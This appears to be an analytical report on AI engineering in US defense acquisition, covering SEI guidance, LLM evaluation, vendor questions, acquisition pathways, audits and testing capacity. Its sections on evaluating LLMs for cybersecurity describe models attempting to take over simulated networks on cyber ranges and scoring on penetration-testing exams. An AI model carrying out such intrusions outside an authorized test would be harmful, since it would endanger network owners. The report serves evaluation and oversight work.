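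An answer can cite its sources and still be unsound. The Air Force's Air University has published a research question on how to verify that LLMs meet the intelligence agencies' standards for analysis, including objectivity, political independence and traceability to sources. Retrieval helps with traceability but does little for objectivity, because an answer can cite five real passages and ignore a sixth that contradicts them.

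Some jobs need neither fine-tuning nor retrieval. O’Hearn and Smith use the example of giving personnel access to military doctrine. Either method would improve a chatbot built for this, but preparing the data takes time and money, and a different kind of system may work better. The Pentagon had already built a language-model tool for a similar purpose, which Brookings' *GAMECHANGER* describes as an application for finding material in the department's huge collection of directives and policies. A good search engine may be enough for a user who wants to read the right paragraph, while an LLM could help one who has to reconcile six directives.

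### Judging a summary

To compare fine-tuning with retrieval, an agency has to measure the quality of the answers. Rallapalli and colleagues asked which metrics to use as one of their two research questions, because archives often lack a correct summary to compare against. Even when one exists, the usual automatic measures can mislead.

Suppose an expert's summary reads "the convoy did not reach the border" and the model writes "the convoy did reach the border". A common metric counts the words they share. All six of the model's words appear in the expert's summary, so precision is 100 percent. They match six of the expert's seven words, so recall is 86 percent. The combined score is 92 percent, even though the model's summary contradicts the expert's. An accurate summary in different words could score under 50 percent.

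In an introduction to evaluating LLM summaries on the SEI blog, Gallagher, Rallapalli and Brooks warn that deploying LLMs without human supervision and evaluation can lead to significant errors. An agency can make human review manageable by having experts list the facts that each summary must include, then counting omissions and invented facts separately. In the convoy example, the model would fail because the list would include "did not reach the border".

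### What a mistake costs and who would catch it

The SEI also studied LLMs as tools for building and buying software. In 2023, Bellomo, Zhang and colleagues wrote *Assessing Opportunities for LLMs in Software Engineering and Acquisition*, a white paper for technical leads and program managers. According to OODA Loop's *Assessing LLM Opportunities and “Highly Consequential” LLM Use Cases*, the white paper sorts example scenarios from both fields into recurring types, lists common concerns with tactics for reducing them, and works through two cases to show managers how to assess their own. One concern was that an organization might have to share proprietary data, such as source code, with a service provider to get the latest models.

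A manager assessing such a use has to weigh the harm an error would do against the effort of catching it. Suppose a document takes three hours to write by hand, and 1 percent of handwritten documents contain a serious error. An LLM produces a draft in 15 minutes, but 10 percent of its drafts contain a serious error. A reviewer spends an hour on each draft and catches 80 percent of the errors, so 2 percent of the reviewed drafts still contain one. The table gives the expected working hours for each approach, with the harm from errors that get through converted into hours and included.

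| If an undetected error costs | LLM, no review | LLM with review | By hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours (notes for an internal meeting) | 0.5 | 1.3 | 3.0 |
| 50 hours (a market survey) | 5.3 | 2.3 | 3.5 |
| 400 hours (a clause in a large contract) | 40.3 | 9.3 | 7.0 |

Each approach is cheapest in one row. The LLM without review is cheapest for the meeting notes, and the LLM with review is cheapest for the market survey. Working without the LLM is cheapest for the contract clause, because the errors that the reviewer misses cost more than the LLM saves. The figures are invented, but a program office could estimate its own in a few weeks by timing the work and having a second reviewer recheck a sample. It should repeat the estimate when it changes models, since using a model that made errors in only 1 percent of drafts would be cheaper than working without an LLM in every row.

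The effort of checking also depends on the kind of error. Robert discusses using an LLM to check software documents against regulations in *Accelerating Software Acquisition Using Generative AI for Regulatory Compliance*. Suppose a document violates 10 of the 200 requirements it must meet, and the LLM flags 12 problems, 8 of them real. A reviewer could check those 12 in an hour, but would have to go through the other 188 requirements to find the two violations the LLM missed. A program office might therefore use the LLM to help a reviewer but hesitate to replace the reviewer with it.

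Slides from the Software Engineering Institute (2025) place projects on a grid according to how much AI the finished system contains and how much AI engineers use to build it. An LLM might write test cases for a radar program that contains no AI, and a good engineer can catch its errors before the radar enters service. If the LLM is part of a planning system, planners encounter its errors while using the system, possibly during an operation. The same error rate can therefore be acceptable in the first project and dangerous in the second.

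### A model that passes the exam

In 2023 OpenAI asked the SEI to help evaluate what its models could do in cybersecurity. Gennari, Lau and Perl of the SEI's CERT division and Parish and Sastry of OpenAI published a white paper on the subject in 2024. According to *SEI and OpenAI Recommend Ways To Evaluate Large Language Models for Cybersecurity*, Carnegie Mellon University's summary of the paper, evaluators were mostly testing what models knew, often with standard exam questions. In one preliminary study, GPT-3.5 Turbo, an early ChatGPT model, aced a common exam for penetration testers, who break into clients' networks with permission.

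The white paper divides a security worker's knowledge into three levels. Theoretical knowledge comes from textbooks, practical knowledge lets someone solve a self-contained problem, and applied knowledge lets them reach a larger goal in an open-ended situation. A multiple-choice exam tests mainly theory. For Perl, the question was whether a model that knows a lot can also use its knowledge in the right order and make trade-offs.

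Quiz scores can exaggerate a model's ability, because LLMs train on vulnerability databases and online discussions of security and may have seen the answers. Suppose 40 percent of a quiz appeared in a model's training data. If the model gets 95 percent of those questions right and 60 percent of the others, it scores 74 percent overall, and the evaluator will overestimate how well it handles new problems.

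Quizzes can give the wrong idea of how a model performs on a long task. If an attack requires ten steps and a model completes each one 90 percent of the time, it will complete the attack only about 35 percent of the time. But if it notices each failure and gets one more try with the same chance of success, the figure rises to about 90 percent. A quiz can't measure whether a model notices that a command failed and tries something else.

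OODA Loop reproduces the SEI's summary of all 14 recommendations, which come under four headings:

- Define the real task. Evaluators should write down how people do it, be cautious about reusing old datasets, and decide whether the model will work alone or with a person.
- Represent the task properly. They should avoid substituting a narrow subtask, build an environment the model can interact with, give it the aids a person would have at work, and leave out the artificial conveniences of exams.
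- Make the evaluation robust. They should decide on the grading in advance, vary the wording, order and names in questions, and watch for test material in the training data.
- Frame the results carefully. They should avoid sweeping claims, estimate best and worst cases, test several current models, and distinguish capability from risk.

The last distinction matters to a buyer because judging risk requires a threat model, an account of who might attack what and how. A model that can find flaws in source code poses little direct risk to a system whose code the attacker can't get. The recommendation on best and worst cases is also useful because performance can vary greatly with the prompt and with how much computation the model uses to reason.

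### From quiz questions to simulated networks

When the SEI and OpenAI published their white paper, evaluators could generate theoretical questions automatically, but they lacked the tools to produce enough practical and applied scenarios or to let an LLM interact with a running system. *SECURE* (2024), a cybersecurity benchmark, cited the white paper in calling for practical tests of work such as vulnerability assessment and incident response.

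Evaluators now have much of what was missing. They can test a model on a cyber range, a simulated network for practicing attacks and defense.

This is the kind of test that Gennari and colleagues wanted. The model works toward an open-ended goal, responds to the results of its own commands, and either takes over the network or doesn't, so grading is much simpler than it is for written answers. The test conditions still matter, because a model that takes over an undefended network might fail when defenders are watching.

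The advice to test several models also applies to these ranges. An agency that tested only one model and saw it fail might conclude that AI could not take over such a network, even though a newer model could soon do so.

The white paper's methods have probably lasted better than its forecast that LLMs would end up supporting human security workers rather than working autonomously. Defending a network differs from attacking one, and organizations may still want people in charge of defense. But models now work as agents that complete long tasks on their own, so an agency should not assume that a model needs a skilled operator to carry out a complex attack. Lau's advice to evaluate the larger system, or how much a model adds to a person's ability, remains useful as long as evaluators also test what the model can do alone.

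### What to ask a vendor

In 2025 the SEI held a workshop on acquiring AI, where participants shared practices they had found useful. O'Hearn and Smith list ten of these practices but don't say how many people took part or how their programs turned out. Several repeat the SEI's founding practices of 2019, such as starting with a mission need and considering whether AI is the best answer, while the advice on dealing with vendors is newer.

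A program office should expect a vendor to explain how it trained the model, what data the model uses, how it makes decisions, and how and when it will change, in terms that technical and nontechnical people can follow. O'Hearn and Smith say a vendor can do this without giving away intellectual property. They also want a system to alert its users when its performance degrades. The last two questions in the table are additions to cover buying LLM services and agents.

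| Question for the vendor | What a useful answer includes |
|---|---|
| How did you train the model, and on what? | Types of data, cutoff dates, any later training for special tasks |
| How does it reach its answers? | Sources it consulted, known weaknesses, test results on similar work |
| When and how will you change it? | Notice period, fixed versions, time for the agency to repeat its tests |
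| How will users know that it is performing badly? | Measures the vendor monitors, thresholds for warnings, who receives them |
| Where do our prompts and documents go? | Location, storage period, who can read them, whether they enter training data |
| What can it do without approval? | Tools, permissions, spending limits, logs and a way to stop it |

Under the workshop's list, buyers should also disregard any system that a vendor describes as opaque or a black box. Taken literally, this would rule out every LLM, because nobody can fully trace how billions of parameters produce an answer. It would also favor vendors who confidently give false explanations over those who admit the limits of current knowledge. A better rule would be to reject vendors who won't disclose what they do know, and to rely on the agency's own tests for the rest.

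Another practice is to run a pilot with military users in realistic conditions before issuing a contract. If a model completes 50 pilot tasks without a serious mistake, the office can be 95 percent confident only that its true rate of serious mistakes is below about 6 percent. If it completes 300 without one, that limit falls to about 1 percent. At 10,000 tasks a month, even a 1 percent rate would mean 100 serious mistakes a month, so the office would also need a plan for catching them.

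O'Hearn and Smith advise choosing modular tools that do specific tasks well and are easy to remove over versatile ones. This extends the SEI's earlier advice on loose coupling to procurement, but it is harder to follow with LLMs, which sell largely because one model can do many jobs. An agency can still keep its documents, test questions and access controls separate from the model so it can switch vendors without rebuilding everything.

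### The Software Acquisition Pathway

A program office also needs a purchasing process that can keep up with the product. The Pentagon designed its traditional process for hardware, with a few major reviews far apart. In 2020 it introduced the Software Acquisition Pathway, which requires a program to show, within a year of first committing development money, that its software is viable and effective for operational use. The SEI helped design and run the pilot programs that shaped the policy. On March 6, 2025, the defense secretary made the pathway the preferred one for all software development in business and weapon systems.

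The pathway replaces a detailed list of requirements with a shorter capability needs statement. For the planners' assistant, a good statement might say that planners need to find the current version of any paragraph within two minutes and see where it came from. It would not specify a model or its size, since a better model may appear before the first release. But O'Hearn and Smith report that some offices paste their old requirements into the new template, while others leave out what architects need to know, such as how reliable and testable the system must be.

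The program and its users also sign a user agreement, which ties the work to results in the field. A common mistake is to sign it with people too far from the daily work. A headquarters official might be satisfied with an assistant that produces polished summaries, while the planners who act on those summaries care more about whether it missed an amendment.

O'Hearn and Smith identify three other common problems. Offices enter the pathway before their staff understand modern software development, choose metrics that expose delays or cost overruns too late, and fail to agree on what the first release should contain. An office could limit the assistant's first release to finding and quoting paragraphs, which testers can check against the orders, and add drafting later.

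Frequent releases suit LLMs because an office can replace a model or correct a document store without waiting years for the next major review. But the deadlines are for delivering a working capability, and O'Hearn and Smith acknowledge that AI adds new activities to conventional software development and changes some of the existing ones. A team may spend much of its first year getting permission to use classified data and preparing it. Unless managers schedule testing from the start, it will be the easiest thing to cut.

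In 2025 the SEI launched the Software Acquisition Go Bag, a collection of guides, templates, webcasts and blog posts meant to help programs use the pathway. By spring 2026 it had published three guides in its starter kit for the pathway, but a guide to acquiring AI was only planned.

### Finding and training the staff

An agency needs staff who can judge a vendor's answers. Frederick, Ross and colleagues drew ten recommendations on developing an AI workforce from the SEI's work with defense organizations. Separately, the SEI and the Department of the Air Force's data and AI office developed a strategy for finding and assessing hidden talent in data and AI among existing staff. This makes sense for classified work because a logistics officer who writes software in their spare time may already have a clearance, which a new specialist may wait months to get.

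An office that buys a commercial model needs fewer people who can train models and more who can test them. It needs subject experts to write private test questions, someone with enough statistics to interpret the results, a security engineer to limit what the model can access, and a contracting officer who knows which contract terms to ask for. If the agency fine-tunes its own model, it also needs cleared staff to collect data and retrain the model when conditions change. O'Hearn and Smith expect this to be difficult to arrange quickly.

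Contracting staff are starting to use LLMs themselves. An article from DVIDS, the Defense Department's media service, describes the tools as a way to reduce drudgery and enhance a professional's core skills without replacing them. But a new contracting officer who has never drafted a clause will struggle to spot a bad one in an LLM's draft, so offices may have to have staff do some work by hand for training, even when the LLM would be faster.

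### Which advice has aged

Mayflower examined how agencies could set up a baseline model when getting any capable LLM onto a secure network took substantial work. For many offices, it is now harder to decide which vendor to use and how much access to give its product. In July 2025, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO) announced agreements worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, partly to develop agents.

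Fine-tuning has probably lost some of its value. Newer models follow formatting instructions much better than 2023 models and can read far longer documents, so a clear prompt and a few examples often do what once required training. An agency should try prompting before it pays for fine-tuning. The reasons for using retrieval with classified documents haven't changed, because they have more to do with controlling access and deleting documents than with the model's ability.

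The Pentagon's early plans for grading models are also dated. Slides from CDAO describe a generative AI task force that began in August 2023 and wanted a "maturity model" to match LLMs to military uses. Listing the abilities each use requires is still worthwhile, but grades for particular models would have gone out of date within months. An office would do better to keep its own tests and run them on every new version.

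Some of the SEI's recent advice also seems behind the technology. O'Hearn and Smith wrote in 2026 that LLMs are worse at retrieving facts than other systems and slower than other options. This warning is fair for a chatbot that answers from memory, but it applies less well to an agent that can search a database, run a calculation and check its own result. Their list of practices includes nothing specific to agents.

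The advice to measure reliability before relying on a model has held up best, but political pressure now favors speed. An executive order in April 2025 and the Pentagon's acquisition strategy of November 7, 2025, both called for faster buying. A memorandum of January 9, 2026, directed the department to become an "AI-first" fighting force. The Software Engineering Institute responded later that month in its podcast *AI for the Warfighter* (2026) that getting AI to military users requires disciplined AI engineering.

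Program offices can move quickly and stay disciplined if they know which tests they can't skip. The Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, found in 2023 that the Pentagon had no department-wide guidance on acquiring AI. Since then, CDAO has published an acquisition page that lists questions for buyers, such as how to include cybersecurity and authorization in the process, and links to a government-wide memorandum on acquiring AI efficiently. O'Hearn and Smith also point to a 2025 standard from the engineering association IEEE for procuring commercial AI. A program manager still has to turn these into pass marks for a particular system.

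The workshop's advice on human oversight needs the most rethinking for agents. It was to make sure that analysts and operators can identify and report mistakes, which works when a person reads each answer. If an agent handles 200 tasks a day and takes 15 actions on each, a person who spends 20 seconds approving every action would need almost 17 hours a day. Approving only the actions that are hard to reverse, such as deleting a file or sending a message outside the agency, would take 20 minutes if they made up 2 percent of the total. The contract would then have to specify which actions need approval, and the agency's own software would have to block them until someone approves them.

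## Whether the practices are used and whether they work

A program office that followed all of this advice would probably get a better system than one that ignored it. But the SEI set out to found a discipline, which takes more than good advice. People also have to learn the practices, managers have to require them, and somebody has to show that the results improve.

### How a craft becomes engineering

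Mary Shaw, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon and the SEI's chief scientist in its first years, has studied for decades what would make software development a branch of engineering. In *Prospects for an engineering discipline of software* (1990), she concluded that software development was not yet a branch of engineering but could become one.

Shaw's later slides, *Progress toward an Engineering Discipline of Software*, use bridges to explain the process. Roman builders learned from failure and repair and did not use mathematics to decide a bridge's size or shape. From the Renaissance to the Industrial Revolution, builders used rules of thumb about proportions to attempt longer spans. Good theories of forces and materials existed by 1700, tables of material properties by 1750, and a formal analysis of a bridge structure by 1850. Pennsylvania's transportation department now requires engineers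 to use software that designs simple bridges automatically. Shaw writes that engineering lets ordinary people do "things that formerly required virtuosos".

A craft therefore becomes a business, with production methods and management, before it becomes engineering. According to InfoQ's *Software* (2015), a report on one of her talks, the step from business to engineering comes from exchanges between commercial practice and science, and especially from writing down what practitioners know. One mark of a mature field is that engineers can analyze a design and predict how the finished product will behave.

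Shaw's account suggests four tests for AI engineering: written knowledge that others can use, training that passes it on, standards that contracts cite, and measured improvement. She cites an estimate that software ideas take 15 to 20 years to go from basic research to wide use. If the count starts with the SEI's 2019 list of practices, AI engineering would reach wide use between 2034 and 2039. The phrase "software engineering" was itself an "aspiration, not description" when it became popular in 1968.

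### Written knowledge and training

The SEI has done best on the first test. Its eleven practices, the MLTE test catalog, the CaTE guidebook and the unsafe-action lists from hazard analysis are reference material that a stranger can use. Engineers can use them to decide what to check, but seldom to predict a result. In slides, Shaw describes guidance on trade-offs as "largely missing" even from ordinary software design, and the three pillars have the same gap.

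NITRD's *U.S. Leadership in Software Engineering & AI Engineering* reports that William Sanders, Carnegie Mellon's dean of engineering, told the June 2023 workshop about new degree programs and online certificate courses in AI engineering. He also named four pillars of the field: engineering AI mechanisms, embedding AI in other systems, using AI to change the engineering process, and respecting ethical constraints. The SEI, which is at the same university, teaches three different pillars. Workshop participants listed unclear terms and assurance frameworks among the problems government agencies face.

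The workshop drew about 70 people from agencies, laboratories and companies, so others share the SEI's concerns. But their agreement with the SEI's research agenda is weak evidence of outside demand, because the institute co-hosted the event, supplied both organizers and gave participants that agenda as a starting point.

### What the maturity model achieved

The SEI has its own precedent for the other two tests. In the late 1980s the Air Force wanted a way to judge whether a bidder could deliver software, and a team under Watts Humphrey at the SEI developed what became the Capability Maturity Model. It rates software organizations on five levels. According to Military & Aerospace Electronics, a level 1 company has unpredictable, poorly controlled processes, a level 2 company has basic project management, a level 3 company documents and standardizes its processes, and a level 4 company manages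 them with measurements. A level 5 company uses the measurements to keep improving.

The model spread because adopting it could help companies win contracts. Government evaluators could consider a bidder's maturity when choosing a contractor, and in 1999 the Pentagon's acquisition chief made level 3 or its equivalent the goal for contractors writing software for the largest programs. Companies that wanted the work paid for training and assessments.

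Herbsleb and colleagues at the SEI published early results from 13 organizations in *Benefits of CMM-Based Software Process Improvement* (1994). The median increase in productivity was 35 percent a year, the median drop in defects reported after release was 39 percent a year, and the median return was about five dollars for each dollar spent. However, only a handful of organizations supplied data for each figure, and companies whose efforts had failed had little reason to take part.

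Harter, Krishnan and Slaughter (2000) provided better evidence in a study of 30 software products from one company. Products built at higher maturity had fewer defects. Reaching that maturity took extra effort, but having fewer defects to fix saved developers more time. The study did not assign products to maturity levels at random, so better managers or easier products could explain part of the difference.

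James Bach, a software tester, made the best-known criticism in *The Immaturity of CMM* (1994). He argued that the model lacked a theoretical basis, paid too little attention to people, and encouraged companies to pursue a higher level instead of better processes. A company could write the documents an assessor wanted to see and go on developing software as before. The evidence of fewer defects makes it unlikely that companies did only this, but they had an incentive to do it because a contract could depend on the rating.

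Shaw's slides list process maturity, the SEI's most successful product, as a production technique, alongside cost and schedule estimation. That places it in her commercial stage. Process maturity made software projects easier to manage but did not give engineers a theory for predicting how a program would behave. AI engineering could also be useful without such a theory.

### Are there contract standards for AI?

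It is unclear whether any defense contract cites the SEI's AI practices the way contracts cited maturity levels. The Department of Defense's 2025 guidebook on developmental testing of AI is only advice unless a program office writes it into a contract.

Pentagon officials may not want a separate standard. SERC (2026), a university research center that works for the department, summarized a September 2025 talk by Matthew Johnson, the Pentagon's chief of responsible AI. He described interpreting existing cybersecurity and safety requirements for AI without adding new rules. His office was also building internal testbeds where the military services could run their own benchmarks, and templates for assurance cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough. If that approach lasts, parts of AI engineering could reach contractors through cybersecurity and safety rules that don't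 mention the discipline by name.

*Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), an audit by the Government Accountability Office, describes an April 2025 memorandum from the White House budget office. The memorandum directs agencies to test AI before awarding a contract, to keep monitoring it afterwards, and to run independent evaluations on data that the vendor can't see and that closely resembles the data the system will handle in use. The SEI gives much the same advice, but the memorandum is binding on civilian agencies. It exempts national security systems, so it doesn't bind many of the programs that the SEI was set up to help.

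### The claim that 85 percent of AI projects fail

Showing that AI engineering improves results requires a baseline. SEI (2021) gave one in an advertisement for a webcast on AI engineering, which said that "around 85% of AI projects fail to move from conceptualization to implementation". It attributed the figure to "recent estimates" but named no source.

The figure probably comes from a press release by the technology research company Gartner (2018), which predicted that through 2022, 85 percent of AI projects would "deliver erroneous outcomes" because of bias in the data, the algorithms or the teams managing them. The release gives no method for the prediction. Packt's *Avoiding AI failure*, a book chapter, calls the origin of the popular version uncertain but suggests that writers misread Gartner's prediction.

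The two claims are nearly opposite. A project that delivers erroneous outcomes has produced a working model that someone is using or at least testing, while the SEI's version is about projects that never get that far. A forecast also can't show how many projects had failed by 2021.

Gartner's *Survey Finds 70 Percent of AI Projects in Digital Commerce Are Successful* (2018) gave a much more favorable figure the same year. About 70 percent of the 307 online retailers and similar organizations surveyed called their AI projects very or extremely successful. That figure is no better as a baseline, because Gartner surveyed only organizations that were already using or piloting AI, and they rated their own projects.

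Even an accurate count of abandoned projects would be hard to interpret. The SEI's first practice is to use AI only where it fits the problem, so a team that follows it will cancel some projects early, and each cancellation would count as a failure. A more useful baseline would record why each project stopped, how much it had spent by then, and how many serious defects users found in the projects that went ahead.

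### Ten practices in a trading system

The most detailed outside test of such practices is *A Case Study on AI Engineering Practices* (Grote and Bogner, 2023), in which one developer at the University of Stuttgart built a system that predicts which stocks will rise and buys them automatically. The study cites the SEI's definition of AI engineering but takes its ten practices from two other lists. Several closely resemble the SEI's, including mixed teams, data checks, monitoring and records that link each prediction to a model version.

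The developer worked for three months and wrote a note each time he applied a practice. Each of the 28 notes included a rating on a five-point scale. One practice was rated very effective, seven effective, one neutral and one ineffective. The table lists six of these practices.

| Practice | Rating | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Work with people from other fields | Very effective | A stockbroker explained that even the best traders profit on only 55–60% of investments, so the developer dropped a 90% target |
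| Test the code that prepares the model's inputs | Effective | Two duplicated lines of code had produced a false accuracy of 99.5% |
| Test on data the model has not seen | Effective | One model scored 65%, compared with over 99% on its own training data |
| Keep measuring quality and drift | Effective | A model scored 63% on ordinary data but 59% on data from the 2008 crash |
| Log predictions with inputs and model version | Neutral | The logs helped only briefly, when the developer was choosing inputs |
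| Express the goal as one simple measure | Ineffective | Estimating profit required a complex simulation |

The ratings are one small team's opinion of its own work, and nobody built a second system without the practices for comparison. Others can check the errors in the table, such as the bug that inflated accuracy to 99.5 percent, so the errors are more convincing than the ratings. Grote and Bogner also published their code and notes.

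The stockbroker's advice shows why the SEI wants subject experts on the team. One model was right on 83 percent of the stocks it picked, and a data scientist looking only at that score would have called it the best model so far. But it would have lost money, which means its average loss must have been more than about 4.9 times its average gain (0.83 ÷ 0.17).

The neutral rating for logging is weaker evidence about the SEI's similar practice of keeping checkpoints, because records matter most after a system has been in service for a while, and this system never reached that point. Grote and Bogner say that monitoring, too, would probably show its real value only after several months of operation.

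### What auditors found in 13 AI purchases

GAO's April 2026 audit is the best public account of how agencies buy AI. The auditors examined 13 acquisitions at four departments and agencies, including the DoD, and analyzed 44 contracts and agreements. They chose a varied sample that doesn't represent all federal AI. The table's column on SEI advice is this report's interpretation, not GAO's.

| Acquisition | What officials told GAO | SEI advice on the same problem |
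|---|---|---|
| Maven, a Pentagon program that began by using AI to analyze drone video | It started without well-defined requirements, so officials could not hold vendors to their weekly deliverables | Agree on testable requirements first |
| Maps of disaster damage for the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) | The model struggled to tell types of dwelling apart, and officials expected errors in new regions. They did not document this, and FEMA kept the vendor for another 12 months | Record a model's limits and learn from its users |
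| A planning tool, also for FEMA | An existing contract was faster to use, but its terms did not let officials require testing after the award | Keep testing after deployment |
| A suicide prevention tool at the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) | Officials retired it because it was not enough of an improvement to justify its cost | Compare AI with simpler or existing methods |

The SEI's practices address these problems, so the institute chose its subjects well. Maven's managers later adopted several of the same remedies. They formed teams of computer scientists, testers, security specialists and product managers, gave several vendors small trial contracts before committing to larger ones, and put more AI requirements into follow-on contracts. But GAO presents these changes as lessons from running the program. Good managers may arrive at the practices without the SEI's help, which supports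 the advice but makes the institute's influence harder to detect.

The audit also found that none of the four organizations systematically collected lessons from its AI purchases, because no policy required it. This is why so little is known about results. VA officials kept no record of what they had learned from the retired suicide prevention tool, although the department had several other AI projects for the same purpose. GAO recommended that all four change their policies, and they agreed. If they follow through, somebody could eventually compare projects that used a given practice with projects that didn't.

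NIST officials told GAO that well-defined, universal tests for AI do not exist yet because AI services are too varied and complex. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems* likewise calls the methods and tools for assessing AI "still emerging". Without a standard test to cite, contracts can still require a test designed for one system, which is what MLTE is for.

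### Fewer people to check

The Pentagon's operational test office (DOT&E) could supply the most credible evidence of improvement, because it judges weapons independently of the programs that build them. In fiscal 2024, DOT&E finished reviewing comments on a department manual for testing AI-enabled and autonomous systems. *Top DOD weapons testers challenged by next-generation warfare* (Bertuca, 2025) reported that the office expected its new manuals to help, but that testers still lacked suitable facilities, tools and expertise for technologies such as AI.

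A reorganization then cut the office's authorized civilian posts from 126 to 30 and its list of programs from 265 to 173, according to a letter from Senator Warren's office (2026) that cites a GAO review. This raised the number of programs per post from about two to almost six. GAO (2026) found that the cuts limit how deeply and broadly the office can oversee weapons, and that a stoppage on a support contract had disrupted access to test data for about two months.

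Programs that use faster purchasing routes get even less attention. According to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026), the office received $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 to extend its oversight of one fast-track route, but by February 2026 it was overseeing only 15 of roughly 110 such programs. Its staff worried that the military services could use the route to avoid some tests.

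These figures cover all weapons, and programs do other testing before operational tests. But AI systems need repeated testing as their models and data change, so a shortage of independent testers probably affects them more than it affects a finished artillery shell. GAO separately compared weapon testing policies with leading practices for product development and made 13 recommendations.

### The same field seen from Munich

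European researchers have begun to treat AI engineering as a separate field. Sofia, Mendez and colleagues (2026), in *Software-Defined Defence*, a white paper from the German research institute fortiss, divide the engineering of modern military systems into software and systems engineering, AI engineering, and network and infrastructure engineering. They focus on the problem that armed forces buy platforms to last for decades, while the AI models on board may need updates within days or hours. They write that a system certified in 2025 may have to carry models trained on data from 2040 without full recertification.

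They want certification to become incremental, so that after changing one module, engineers would re-examine only the safety arguments that depend on it. This would save a great deal of work, but entangled data makes it difficult, because engineers would have to trace how a change affects other components before deciding what they could safely leave alone.

The white paper shows that the category makes sense to people outside the SEI, but not that the methods work in war. Sofia and colleagues say that existing safety certification was not built for components that learn their behavior, and that many civilian methods remain unproven against an active enemy. Their schedule runs from adversarial testing in 2026 and 2027 to trials under real operational conditions in 2029 and 2030. Like the SEI, fortiss has an interest in the field's growth, since it offers itself as a partner for the work.

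### Is ordinary software engineering enough?

Some engineers doubt that AI needs a discipline of its own. Kang and Shaw (2024) point out in *tl;dr* that software engineering has absorbed radical ideas from AI before. Linked lists, automatic memory management and exploratory programming all came from AI research, though most programmers have forgotten this. Engineers also routinely use conventional software whose code they have never read, so opaque components are not new.

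Kang and Shaw also cite a National Academies study that attributed only 3 percent of software accidents to bugs, and the rest to poorly understood requirements and usability problems. When a Lufthansa jet overran a wet runway in 1993, its software's designers had assumed that wheels on the ground would be spinning, but they were sliding on water. A vehicle detector can fail for a similar reason if its designers assumed desert light, and software engineers already know to look for such assumptions.

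The objection is right about much of the SEI's list. Versioning, loose coupling and mixed teams are good software engineering practices illustrated with AI examples, and the SEI calls software engineering an essential starting point. But Kang and Shaw also say that AI adds assumptions about data that can drift, and that software engineers will have to rethink what correctness means. Testing a model also takes statistics that few software engineers have learned, as the flawed blur test in MLTE's own example shows. AI engineering is better understood as a specialty within software and systems engineering than as a separate profession.

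### A name with two meanings

In the software industry, "AI engineering" now often means something narrower. Shawn Wang's essay *The Rise of the AI Engineer* (2023) used "AI engineer" for developers who build products on models trained by other companies. Chip Huyen's book *AI Engineering* (2025), which shares its title with the SEI's 2019 paper, is about building applications with foundation models (large general-purpose models such as LLMs).

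As a result, an agency that advertises for an AI engineer may get applicants who are skilled with prompts, document retrieval and agents but have never calculated a confidence interval or planned a test with military users. A contract that asks for "AI engineering" without defining it could go to a firm that offers either set of skills. The agency would do better to list the tasks it needs done.

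The two meanings of AI engineering overlap, because someone who builds on a commercial model still has to test it, limit its access and prepare for its errors. GAO reports that the General Services Administration, which buys for the whole government, runs performance tests on leading models for its chatbot service, partly to see whether new versions justify their higher prices. This counts as both application work under Wang's definition and sound evaluation under the SEI's. The SEI probably no longer determines what the term means outside defense, but that matters less than whether application builders learn to test.

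### Authority, approval and speed

The most serious objection is that technical guidance has little effect compared with deadlines, contract rules and the people who approve systems. *The AI Acquisition Nexus* (Courtney, 2026) describes an order to adopt AI at "wartime speeds". The Software Engineering Institute replies that speed requires disciplined engineering. That may be true over a program's life, but it doesn't help a manager who has to field something this quarter.

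Slow approval can weaken testing as much as pressure for speed can. VA leaders told GAO that some contracts take two years to award, including up to a year for approval. Such delays push offices toward existing contracts, as happened with FEMA's planning tool, and those contracts may not allow tests that a new one could have required. Engineers could not fix that after the award, even if they knew every SEI practice.

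Guidance is still useful to officials who have the authority to act on it. Maven's managers needed to know which measures to ask for when they added the missing requirements, and an official who can reject a model needs a test that distinguishes good models from bad ones. But the Pentagon now seems to lack independent testers more than it lacks advice about testing AI. A contract clause giving the government the right to test each new version on its own data, with enough staff to use that right, would probably improve reliability more than a new guidebook.
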